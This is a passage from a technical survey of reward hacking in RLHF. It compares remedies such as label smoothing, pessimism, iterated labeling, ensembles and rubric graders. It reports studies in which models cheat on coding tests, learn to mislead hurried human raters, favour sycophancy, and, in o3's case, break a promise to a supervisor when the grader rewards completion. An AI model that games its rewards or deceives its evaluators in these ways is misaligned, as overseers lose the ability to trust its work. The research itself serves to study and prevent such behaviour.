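| Penalty for each detected cheat | Recovered and kept improving |
| Cheats removed before imitation | Reached about 0.78, the highest |

The filter requires an exact check of every answer once, before training, while the penalty requires a detector for edited files that runs on every attempt. The penalties tested were 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, so a cheat still received some reward. With a penalty of 0.25, a cheat gets 0.75, which is more than an honest attempt gets on average at any problem the model solves less than three-quarters of the time.

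The filter prevented hacking over the range tested, but Khalifa and colleagues tried it on only one model, which had not discovered cheating without the examples. Cheating still received full reward. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct cheated on about 60% of problems, and cleaner imitation data would not have stopped it because it learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone.

### Softening labels that may be wrong

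Preference data rarely allow an exact check, so a team often knows that some comparisons are wrong without knowing which. Label smoothing treats every label as slightly doubtful. The ordinary loss, −log σ(Δ), keeps falling as the gap Δ between the winner's and loser's scores grows. A flexible network can therefore learn an enormous gap from a single mistaken label. Smoothing replaces the loss with

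−(1 − ε) log σ(Δ) − ε log σ(−Δ),

which is lowest at Δ = log((1 − ε)/ε). For ε = 0.1 that is a gap of 2.2 points, and for ε = 0.01 it is 4.6. Wider gaps increase the loss.

Label smoothing makes the reward model more cautious about the size of a preference, but it does not correct for noisy labels. Suppose people prefer one reply 90% of the time and random errors flip 10% of the labels. The labels then favor that reply 82% of the time, and smoothing with ε = 0.1 lowers the target further, to about 76%. Recovering the original 90% would require raising the target instead. Smoothing makes most sense when each pair has a single label that the network could memorize. It also does not change rankings, so if the comparisons favor D over B, the smoothed reward model will too.

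Soft labels can instead record how sure a judge was. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) assigns a probability of 1 − ε when a language model judges one reply better, and ½ when it judges a tie. The inverse of σ converts these probabilities into reward differences, so a tie becomes zero. For human labels with a preference strength from 1 to 3, the paper multiplies the loss by that strength. This makes strong preferences count for more in training but doesn't cap the reward difference as smoothing does.

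### Keeping to data that show good behavior

The choice of data can matter more than the reward. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms on simulated robot tasks. In many of the datasets, they negated the true rewards or replaced them with zeros or random numbers. On several datasets, the policies trained on these altered rewards did better than the behavior in the data, and a few did better than policies trained on the true reward.

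A small gridworld shows how this can happen. The agent should reach a key and avoid lava. In the data, episodes that touch lava end early, while an agent that reaches the key can stay there forever. A pessimistic learner assumes the worst about anything beyond the data, so it prefers paths where the data don't run out. Those paths lead to the key, whatever the rewards are. Li and colleagues call this preference a survival instinct.

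Their theorem treats such a learner as maximizing the given reward under the constraint that it stays within the data's support. For a given set of possible rewards, the data have a positive bias of 1/ε if every solution to this constrained problem comes within ε of the best possible true return, whichever reward from the set the learner receives. Approximate solutions may fall short by a little more. If the data have this bias and cover everything the best policy does, the learned policy's true return falls short of the best by at most ε plus a term that shrinks to zero with more data and more pessimism. The policy's chance of leaving the data's support shrinks in the same way.

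The proof uses the fact that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm does nearly as well as possible under every reward that matches the given one on the data. One of those rewards subtracts a large penalty for leaving the data, so a policy that does well under it must almost always stay within the data.

In the four-reply example, suppose the data cover only A and B. A fully pessimistic learner then chooses A, B or a mixture of the two under any reward, even a negated one. The worst outcome is a true reward of 1.0 against a best of 1.8, so ε is 0.8. If the data also cover D and the reward for D is still too high, the learner picks D and ε rises to 2.8.

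Li and colleagues warn that wider coverage improves the best policy a learner can find with the true reward but can make the learner more sensitive to a wrong one. In the Hopper and Walker2d walking tasks, episodes end when the robot falls, so long episodes tend to be good ones. Two provably pessimistic algorithms did well there with wrong rewards, but they did worse on datasets that mixed the behavior of many policies and so offered many ways to survive. In HalfCheetah, where all episodes have the same length, wrong rewards led at best to something like imitation in most cases. Not every pessimistic algorithm benefits, since Conservative Q-learning failed almost completely with wrong rewards on Walker2d.

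Researchers can create the helpful bias deliberately by filtering the data. On a set of safety tasks, Li and colleagues deleted every step that carried a safety cost and ran ordinary offline algorithms on the rest. This worked about as well as the best specialized safety methods, except on tasks that involved moving in a circle.

Preference data are less suited to this approach because half of the replies lost their comparisons, so staying within the data doesn't guarantee quality. BSPO, which steers the policy toward tokens in the reward model's training replies, therefore still relies on the scores to separate good replies from bad ones. A team could restrict the support to winning replies, but would then have to trust the labels. The bias can also be harmful. Li and colleagues note that even the right reward won't produce the right policy if the data mostly show behavior the user doesn't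 want.

### Labeling what the policy now writes

Wider coverage is safer if it comes with correct labels. Suppose annotators compare B with D, B wins, and retraining lowers D's score to −1 in all five reward models. C then has the highest mean score, 2.0 against 1.9 for B, but WCO selects B. The new label corrects the error about D that all five models shared, and WCO avoids the error about C because the models disagree on it.

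D is hard to find because the reference policy almost never produces it. The policy trained with β = 0.2 gives D 48% of the time, so about half the pairs drawn from it compare D with another reply. Optimization leads the policy to the reward model's errors, so sampling from the trained policy is a good way to find them. This is why teams use iterated RLHF, in which they train a policy, collect comparisons of its replies, retrain the reward model and repeat.

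*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy, proxy reward models of 70 or 160 million parameters and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. Each round added labels for 1,000 prompts, then ran 6,000 steps of PPO with a very weak KL penalty. In the first round, the gold reward collapsed and became negative once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high KL divergences when each round started from the original model.

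Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best. The pooled reward model had four times as much data as the first one, which probably explains part of its lead. But the amount of data can't explain all of it, because training only on the newest comparisons also improved greatly on the first round with no more data. With the smaller proxies, combining the reward models from different rounds did not match pooling. With the larger ones, taking either the mean or the minimum of the models' scores came close.

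Starting each round from the original model was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round's endpoint often could not recover from overoptimizing the old reward model, even when trained against a corrected one. Their average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds.

Gains faded after about three rounds, and every combination of choices still left some overoptimization after four. Iterated RLHF therefore slowed reward hacking in these experiments but did not prevent it. Each round corrects the errors that the last policy exploited, but the next policy can exploit others.

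### Reweighting old labels

New labels are expensive, so Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to get more from the existing ones. A reward model that can't represent human preferences exactly has to compromise, and ordinary training chooses the compromise that works best on the reference policy's replies. As the policy moves, a different compromise would be better. Their method multiplies each comparison's loss by

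w = (π(y_chosen)/π_ref(y_chosen)) · (π(y_rejected)/π_ref(y_rejected)),

which makes the average loss match what it would be on pairs drawn from the current policy π.

These weights can be extreme. For the policy trained with β = 0.2, a comparison of B with D gets a weight of about 940, while one of A with B gets 0.04. A few comparisons could then determine the whole reward model. The paper's error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight and applies to the reward model's loss, not to the quality of the policy. Reweighting also can't help with D if no comparison includes it.

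The language model experiments raised the weights to the power 0.001 to keep them stable. A weight of 940 then becomes 1.007, and even a weight of e¹⁰⁰, which is possible for long replies, becomes only 1.1. The correction is therefore far weaker than the one in the theory.

The results were still good. After three stages of training and reweighting, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model won 73.6% of comparisons with reference summaries on TL;DR, against 62.9% for ordinary PPO. An 8-billion-parameter gold model judged the comparisons. Gains on a chatbot task were only about three percentage points. But the method also moves the KL penalty's reference to the current policy at each stage and resets the critic. Another experiment, with one random seed, tested these changes separately.

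| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| Critic reset only | 60.0% |
| New KL reference, original reward model | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Most of the improvement came from moving the KL reference, which works much like the reference resets in the gradient regularization experiments. The reweighted reward model may also help, but a gain of a few points from a single seed is weak evidence, especially when the weights are nearly equal.

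### Asking a stronger judge

Xu and colleagues send only the comparisons their reward model is uncertain about to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that writes out its analysis before giving a verdict. Easy comparisons don't need a more capable judge. Their reward model scores pairs instead of single replies, which avoids the mismatched score scales that are a problem for WCO and UWO.

Its uncertainty depends on how far a pair's features lie from those of the 6,766 training pairs, much as in AdvPO. This uncertainty is separate from the predicted probability that one reply wins. A probability near ½ may mean that people really disagree, which a stronger judge can't settle. The next table shows accuracy on two sets of reply pairs with known preferences when the judge saw just over 40% of the pairs.

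| Test | No judge | Random pairs to judge | Uncertain pairs to judge | All pairs to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 87.3% | 89.1% | 91.6% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | 68.0% | 77.1% | 81.9% | 88.1% |

Choosing pairs by uncertainty clearly beat choosing them at random, but the benefit was smaller during reinforcement learning. On Arena-Hard, a set of open-ended questions, the win rate was 28.1% without the judge, 29.8% when the judge handled 18.3% of comparisons, chosen by uncertainty, and 28.5% when it handled a similar number chosen at random. At the lowest routing rate, random selection scored 26.5%, worse than using no judge, so differences of a point or two may be noise. Xu and colleagues did not track whether quality later fell, so these results don't show that routing slows or prevents overoptimization.

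Most pessimistic methods lower a score when it is uncertain. Routing has the score checked instead, so a good but unusual reply can keep its reward. But the uncertainty signal still has to flag the right cases, and a router based on ensemble disagreement would send C to the judge and leave D alone. In these experiments, the verdicts affected only the current policy update. Xu and colleagues suggest also using them to retrain the reward model so that it doesn't keep making the same mistake.

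### Optimism when collecting labels

A fifth reply, E, could have a true reward of 3 but get the same five scores as C: 4, 4, 4, −1 and −1. No rule based only on the scores can tell E from C, so WCO ranks both last. That is sensible if the team has to choose a policy now. But if the team is still collecting labels, the policy avoids E, nobody compares E with other replies, and its scores stay wrong. An optimistic learner would use the highest plausible score, try both replies and soon discover which one is good.

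Optimism depends on new labels to correct its overestimates. With a fixed dataset none will arrive, so pessimism is safer.

Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, put both cases into one objective, VPO. Let L(r) be the loss of reward model r on the comparisons, and J*(r) the highest value of reward minus KL penalty that any policy could reach if r were correct. VPO chooses the r that minimizes

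L(r) − s · α · J*(r),

with s = +1 when the team can collect new labels and s = −1 when the data are fixed. The constant α sets the strength. With s = +1, training favors reward models that promise a high return somewhere, and the policy goes there to find out. With s = −1, it favors reward models that promise little, which is the same idea as PET.

An optimist could increase J* simply by adding a constant to all the scores, which leaves L(r) unchanged. VPO prevents this by fixing the average reward of some chosen policy, π_cal, at zero. The formula for the best KL-penalized policy then turns the whole objective into the DPO loss plus

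s · α · β · (average of log π(y) − log π_ref(y) over replies from π_cal).

Optimism pushes the policy away from π_cal and pessimism pulls it closer, and neither requires measuring uncertainty. In a test with ten options, optimistic VPO did slightly worse than the plain estimate over the first 100 rounds but better in the long run. Pessimistic VPO did better than the plain estimate at every size of fixed dataset. The theorems assume that reward is a linear function of known features. In the online theorem, the total shortfall over T rounds grows roughly as √T, multiplied by a factor of e^(2C + C/β), where C limits the size of the reward's weights. With C = 3 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 4 × 10¹⁵, so the bound shows how the shortfall scales but gives no useful numerical limit.

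Other methods add optimism more directly. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) adds a bonus for uncertainty to each estimated reward, whereas a pessimistic method would subtract a margin. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) adds a bonus to the version of DPO that collects new comparisons as it trains, so that the policy can explore replies outside the initial model's support. The KL penalty works against such bonuses. At β = 0.2, making a reply a million times more likely requires a bonus of about 2.8 points. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) proves that some earlier bonuses can fail to produce optimism under a KL penalty.

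There is also a case for using neither. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a learner that uses its current estimate without adjustment and applies only the KL penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this penalty prevents the best policy from changing a reply's probability by more than a factor of e^(1/β) in either direction. Every reply therefore keeps some chance of appearing, so the learner explores without a bonus, and its total shortfall grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) counts only the reward lost by choosing the top-ranked reply. It proves that this total stays bounded however long learning continues, provided the best reply leads all others by some minimum margin.

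Both results assume that the true preferences are among those the model can represent, so enough comparisons will correct every error. The number needed can be impractically large, though. Wu and colleagues' bound includes the same factor of e^(1/β), which grows exponentially as 1/β increases. A reply that the reference policy gives once in a billion draws could still appear, but no annotation budget is large enough to make that likely.

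Optimism also has a drawback, because it means deliberately generating replies that may be bad. That is acceptable when only annotators see them, but much less so when the policy serves users. A team could therefore explore optimistically with a separate copy of the policy, label what it finds, and then train the released policy pessimistically on all the comparisons. Mei and colleagues tested their optimistic and pessimistic versions in separate settings, not in sequence in one pipeline.

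## Which reward errors uncertainty fails to flag

Pessimism in the reward model or the critic works only if something identifies the scores that a policy will exploit. The error behind those scores may be common to all the reward models, come from the human labels, or lie in a test or grader that rewards the wrong thing. The source of the error determines whether anything identifies those scores and, if nothing does, whether limits on the policy or better data can help.

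### Errors that every reward model shares

Coste and colleagues used labels from a gold model to get their encouraging results for ensembles. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (*Helping or Herding?*, 2023) used mostly human preferences and reached a less hopeful conclusion. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. For each task, they fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models at each size. The tasks were TL;DR summaries, helpful dialogue, and news summaries that had to be consistent with the article.

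The 25 reward models had similar accuracy on held-out comparisons. The largest ones averaged 71.4% on TL;DR, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Their differences showed up under optimization. When one model picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its choice 2.21 points above an average summary. Other models with the same pretraining scored that choice 1.96 points above average, and models with different pretraining scored it 1.68 points above. Reward models that share their pretraining therefore seem to share more errors.

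The next table compares single reward models with ensembles of five reward models whose scores were averaged. A larger reward model, trained on the same data, evaluated the outputs.

| Test | Single model | Different fine-tuning seeds | Different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, best of 64, 3B: win rate | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Dialogue, best of 32, 3B: win rate | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |
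| TL;DR, PPO, 3B, β = 0.01: reward | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.37 |
| TL;DR, PPO, 220M, β = 0.1: reward | −0.40 | −0.39 | −0.37 |
| TL;DR, PPO, 220M, β = 0.01: reward | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |

Different pretraining helped, but with the smallest reward models a weaker KL penalty still made the summaries worse, so the ensembles slowed overoptimization without preventing it. Pessimism did not improve the best-of-64 result. Subtracting the standard deviation gave 89.5% and taking the lowest score gave 88.3%, compared with 90.0% for the mean. The judge's scores may also have been too high, because it was trained on the same comparisons as the models it was judging. Scores from a second judge, PaLM 2, which was not trained on those comparisons, declined more under PPO.

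Eisenstein and colleagues looked for specific hacks that survived ensembling. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies in the dialogue data were lists, compared with about 50% of the policy's replies after PPO against the ensemble. TL;DR summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they copied from the post. News summaries trained for consistency became short and dropped their numbers, presumably because a summary with few claims is hard to contradict. Training against individual members of the ensemble mostly moved the policy in the same direction as training against the whole ensemble.

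### Why disagreement misses them

Ensembles tend to estimate uncertainty well for close calls but underestimate it far from the training data. Suppose five reward models add 0.9, 0.95, 1.0, 1.05 and 1.1 points for each item in a list. A reply with one item then beats a reply with no list with a probability of 71% to 75%, depending on the model. With ten items, the probability is above 99.9% under all five models, so they barely disagree about which reply wins.

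The scores spread out as the list grows, but too slowly to help. The lowest score rises by 0.9 points per item, so WCO rewards longer lists without limit. UWO with λ = 0.5 penalizes the growing variance, but its reward keeps rising until the list reaches 200 items. All five models have learned the same wrong trend, and the small differences between their slopes don't show whether it should continue.

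Afrin and Shihab prove that no method using only the ensemble's scores can detect an error that all its models share. Each model's score is the true reward q plus that model's error. If q were higher by h and every model's error lower by h, the scores would be the same, and so would every measure of disagreement. This holds even if h differs between replies, as long as it averages zero over them. The five scores near 3 for reply D therefore fit a true reward of 3 with tiny errors just as well as a true reward of −1 with a shared error of 4. Telling these cases apart requires a judgment from outside the ensemble.

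One outside judge isn't enough, because its own mistakes look like shared errors. Two judges with independent errors would be enough, because the product of their errors averages to zero, but such judges are hard to find. Afrin and Shihab compared two from different model families, and their scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on math problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. The method also needs many judgments. With 80 pairs of answers, the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, far larger than the typical variance they were trying to bound, which was 0.017. They estimate that a useful bound would take around 100,000 pairs.

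### Variety, distance and limits on the policy

Eisenstein and colleagues varied only the seeds of their models, but judges from different developers can also share many errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found that nine language models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges on a labeling task. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. About half of these shared errors came from answering "contradiction" too readily. Shared errors also weaken training against a varied panel. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, the policy trained against judges from four model families found strategies that worked on all of them.

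Eisenstein and colleagues recommend uncertainty measures that account for distance from the preference data, as AdvPO's later did. These measures can flag a reply even when every reward model scores it highly. They should work best on hacks that make each reply unusual, such as a summary far longer than any in the data. Lists are harder to flag because 8% of the training replies were already lists. Each new list may resemble those replies, and the hack consists of writing lists too often. BSPO's critic would probably fail to flag this hack too, since lists are made of ordinary tokens.

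Penalties on the policy need no uncertainty signal, but they only weakly resist a shift toward lists. If the reference policy writes lists 8% of the time, raising that to 50% adds about 0.6 nats of KL divergence. The ordinary PPO run in the PET experiments moved 9 nats even with a KL penalty. These penalties are much more effective against rare replies like reply D. Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee applies to both kinds of shared error, but only as far as people's judgments of ordinary replies can be trusted.

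New data works best here. The original raters showed no preference for lists, so the reward models seem to have learned to favor them by extrapolation. Having raters compare the trained policy's list-filled replies with plainer ones would probably correct all the models at once, because the raters don't share the models' error.

### When the raters prefer the wrong answer

Uncertainty estimates can miss reward errors that come from the raters themselves. In the experiments of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality than replies that did not flatter them, in both hypothetical scenarios and live conversations. A reward model trained on such ratings should favor flattery, and more ratings would only make it more certain. Uncertainty is low for these replies because they lie well inside the training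 distribution and the ensemble's members score them similarly.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes how RLHF amplifies a bias in the labels, assuming unlimited comparisons so that no uncertainty is left. For example, suppose that when a user states a false belief, raters mildly favor agreement, choosing a reply that agrees over one that corrects it 62% of the time. Bradley–Terry training turns this into a score gap of about 0.5 points. If the reference policy agrees with the user 30% of the time, the best policy at β = 0.2 multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^(0.5/0.2), or about 12, and agrees 84% of the time.

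Limits on the policy do little to stop this, because the reference policy already gives bad replies often. A policy that always agrees with false beliefs is only 1.2 nats from this reference policy, and a quantilizer with q = 0.3 could also agree every time. The limits help most when the reference policy rarely agrees.

To measure how often real reward models favor sycophantic replies, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each and scored them with public reward models. On 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. As n grew, best-of-n sampling made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others. No human raters compared these replies, so the experiment can't separate the raters' bias from the reward models'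 own errors.

Raters can also make honest mistakes, and training can make those mistakes more frequent. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people check a model's answers from before and after RLHF, giving them three minutes for a question about a long passage and ten minutes for a program. There were two reward models for the passage questions, one trained on people's ratings of similar answers and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. For programming, the model was rewarded for passing two simple tests, chosen to imitate how people check code.

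| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval (points) | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The outputs were barely more correct than before. The trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and wrote tangled programs that passed the checkers' own tests. Models trained on true correctness misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause. Wen and colleagues also tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal state, but it did little better than chance here. A similar probe had detected deliberately planted bad behavior almost perfectly.

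This undermines the main remedy for shared errors. If a team collects new labels on the trained policy's replies from the same hurried raters, many of those labels will repeat the error. The data are still the best place to correct it, but raters need something that improves their labels, such as more time, expert help or a way to check facts.

Another option is to drop unreliable raters. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that inconsistent answers in two RLHF datasets leaned in a particular direction, so they would not average out. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. This shows how much the choice of raters matters, but not that the new verdicts are correct. A consistency filter would also keep raters who consistently prefer flattery.

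A team that already knows about a bias can correct the reward model without using uncertainty at all. Shapira and colleagues subtract a penalty from replies that agree with a false belief:

λ = β · log(m₁/m₀), or zero if this is negative,

where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's agreeing and correcting replies. In the example above λ is 0.5, which returns the agreement rate to 30%. They prove that, among all policies that agree no more often than the reference policy, the corrected one is closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF policy. It requires a way to detect both false beliefs and agreement with them, and the policy may learn to exploit the detector. They have not tested this correction in a full training run.

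### Tests that pass wrong programs

Many current systems train on rewards that are not learned from human preferences, such as whether a program passes its tests. If the tests pass an incorrect program, running them again gives the same result, so there is no variance to subtract. A critic that predicts that result perfectly still predicts the wrong reward.

Zhang (2026) explains in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* why a weak test suite's errors differ from random noise. Earlier work found that reinforcement learning tolerates random errors in up to 15% of pass-or-fail verdicts, because the errors change from one attempt to the next and average out. A weak test suite accepts the same wrong program every time, so its errors don't average out. Such suites are common. An audit Zhang cites found that 25% to 28.5% of the tasks it examined in two public coding benchmarks accepted at least one wrong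 solution.

Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 250 short Python tasks, basing the reward on either the original tests (about three per task) or a separate set of about a hundred. Of the 2,821 rewarded programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set, an audit confirmed that about 48% were wrong. These errors did little damage, since on new tasks the model trained with the larger set scored only 0.2 percentage points higher, with an upper confidence limit of 0.75. The share of false passes also didn't grow over the 400 training steps, even without a KL penalty.

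The formula for the best KL-penalized policy suggests why. When every passing program earns the same reward, training multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. If 40% of a model's attempts at a task are right and another 5% are wrong but pass, even unlimited optimization leads to 89% right and 11% wrong. The true reward rises throughout. This fits Zhang's finding that the untrained models already wrote the same wrong programs. It also means that limits on the policy do little to prevent these errors, since they are not unusual behavior for the untrained model.

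The formula treats each prompt separately, but a real network can apply a trick learned on one prompt to others, as the cheating models in Countdown-Code did. The wrong programs in Zhang's study looked like honest attempts and shared no trick, and the models were small, so the result may not hold for larger models or longer runs.

Working on the data can help here too, because a team can look for weak tests before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the model before training and counted those that passed the original tests but failed a larger set. This count had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the false reward each task gave during training. It is a useful warning sign, but it comes from better tests rather than from uncertainty about the existing ones.

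### Graders with a checklist

When no test can determine whether a reply is good, a language model often grades it against a written rubric, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria the grader marks as met. The grader can misjudge a criterion, or the rubric can omit something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separate these two errors in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. They then checked the results with three more-capable models from different developers, using the same rubrics.

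Every 25 steps, the three checkers reviewed the criteria the training grader had newly marked as met. With the weak grader, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With the stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the weak grader's policy peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The stronger grader's policy was still improving at the end.

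The stronger grader made about a seventh as many of these mistakes, but in nearly the same proportions. Both graders gave full credit for half-met criteria, credited replies with claims they never made, and accepted loosely related content. The members of a panel of such graders would probably share many errors, as reward models do.

Using a stronger grader didn't fix the rubrics. Judges who used the rubric still preferred the trained policy, while judges who assessed the replies without it preferred the original model. Training had made replies more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Most of the gains came from criteria that a reply meets by including something, so adding material raised the score. Uncertainty about whether a reply meets the written criteria doesn't reveal that a criterion is missing.

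Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no outside grader. They had the policy write replies with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely the same policy was to write those replies without the rubric. This gap narrows as the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. In all four main runs, the gap was narrowest within 100 steps of the point where the checkers' score peaked, so a team could use it to decide when to stop training. But those checkers used the same rubric, and the gap should keep narrowing even when a policy is learning to satisfy a bad rubric.

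### Models that side with the grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found signs that OpenAI's o3 works out what the grader rewards and supplies it, which is different from stumbling on one faulty test. They took checkpoints from a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training, and fine-tuned two copies of each on different sets of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set swaps what the grader rewards and what the leadership wants.

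Both copies then faced a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, even though they needed it to finish the task. Copies of a late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding completion, and 9% when the documents described it as rewarding honesty. For copies of an early checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%.

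Later checkpoints also increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference on harmless choices of coding style, averaged over 14 coding tests, rather than the preferences of users, leadership or the law. When the documents described a conflict between two of those other parties instead, the results changed much less during training. Training a model to cheat on tests had a similar effect. In one comparison, the average shift toward the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

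This evidence is limited because the o3 results come from a single training run and mostly short tasks, and the increase was uneven across tests. Fine-tuning on the documents may also have changed the models in ways nobody checked. Still, Højmark and colleagues considered several other explanations, including that later checkpoints absorb documents better, and found that none accounted for the pattern.

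If the pattern is general, it weakens any remedy that relies on catching errors one at a time. A model that follows its grader behaves like a well-intentioned one wherever the grader is right, so the reward can't distinguish them. Penalizing one detected cheat may only teach such a model which cheats the detector catches. Keeping the policy close to the reference policy should limit the tendency, but many teams switch off the KL penalty in this kind of training. Removing cheats from the imitation data, as in Countdown-Code, and fixing the tests leave less to exploit, but only for faults that somebody has found.

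The remaining option is to look for a signal other than uncertainty in the models themselves. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represents easily hacked environments differently from others, and that suppressing its representation of the grader lowered its training reward. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) work from the policy's outputs instead. They train a network to distinguish an RLHF-trained model's replies from the original model's, which recovers an approximation of the reward that training optimized. They then split that reward into features and flag those that contribute unusually strongly to known examples of hacking.

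The flagged features identified hacked replies with more than 90% precision, and removing or penalizing them reduced hacking while keeping capabilities within 3% of the original model's. This approach could catch a shared preference for lists or a bias toward flattery, however confident the reward models are. But it needs hacked examples to start from, so someone must already have noticed the hack.

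## Comparing placements within one pipeline

It's hard to tell which placement works best by comparing results across studies, because the studies use different models, data and training lengths. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues came closest to a controlled comparison in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained the same policies with four pessimistic methods on preference data from the same source. UWO subtracts an ensemble's disagreement from the reward. AdvPO assumes the worst reward-model weights that are plausible given the data. BSPO steers the policy toward tokens found in the reward model's training replies. Their own method, SignCert-PO, applies pessimism in the training update.

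### Caution in the update itself

The baseline was Dr.GRPO, a version of GRPO that computes each reply's advantage as its score minus the group's average score, without dividing by the standard deviation. SignCert-PO weakens or reverses an advantage when a small change to the reward model's final layer could flip the advantage's sign.

Let h be a reply's feature vector in the reward model, h̄ the group's average and w the weights of the final layer. The advantage is A = wᵀ(h − h̄), so changing the weights by δ changes the advantage by δᵀ(h − h̄). For a given size of δ, the effect is largest when δ points along h − h̄. The smallest change that can flip the sign therefore has length

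Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖.

SignCert-PO's multiplier, 1 − ε/Δ, comes from assuming the worst change of length ε separately for each reply. Using a single worst case for the group's total advantage would give no signal, because the advantages in a group add up to zero whatever the weights.

The method sets ε to a chosen quantile q of the Δ values in each batch. With q = 0.4, the 40% of replies with the smallest Δ get a negative weight, which reverses their training updates. For example, if ε‖h − h̄‖ is 0.5 for every reply, an advantage of 2 shrinks to 1.5, but 0.1 becomes −0.4 and −0.1 becomes +0.4. Among near-average replies, the update therefore favors those that the reward model ranks slightly lower.

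SignCert-PO needs neither an ensemble nor the preference data, and its steps took no longer than Dr.GRPO's. But it treats all directions in feature space as equally uncertain, whereas AdvPO uses the preference data to work out which directions the data cover. Ono and colleagues found that Δ predicts robustness to more than changes in the final layer. Its rank correlation with how often the sign survived random changes to all the reward model's weights was 0.72.

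In the four-reply example, the method can miss that D needs more caution than B. Suppose a group contains seven copies of plain reply A and one other reply, whose features lie at distance v from A's. Then Δ equals the score gap divided by v for all eight replies. Using the mean scores, the gap is 0.9 if the other reply is B and 2.0 if it is D. If B and D are equally far from A, Δ is more than twice as large for D, so the method reduces D's advantage proportionally less than B's. D must be more than 2.2 times as far from A as B is before the method reduces its advantage proportionally more.

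Unfamiliar features also explain little of the measured gain. When Ono and colleagues based the weights only on the size of the advantage, a Pythia 1B policy won 54.3% of comparisons, compared with 60.0% for the full method and 21.0% for Dr.GRPO. About 85% of the improvement over Dr.GRPO therefore came from changing how training treats near-average replies.

### The ranking changes with the model and the task

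The comparison used TL;DR summaries and AlpacaFarm instructions, with policies from the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families. For all methods except UWO, the reward model was the same size as the policy. The table shows how often each policy's replies at the end of training beat the dataset's reference replies, as judged by the gold model.

| Method | TL;DR, Pythia 1B | TL;DR, Qwen 1.5B | TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | TL;DR, Qwen 3B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 3B |
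|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.7% | 27.3% | 25.2% | 35.6% | 37.8% | 47.9% |
| Dr.GRPO | 21.0% | 66.9% | 63.6% | 89.9% | 26.9% | 42.3% |
| UWO | 6.1% | 59.6% | 38.1% | 81.8% | 38.3% | 46.9% |
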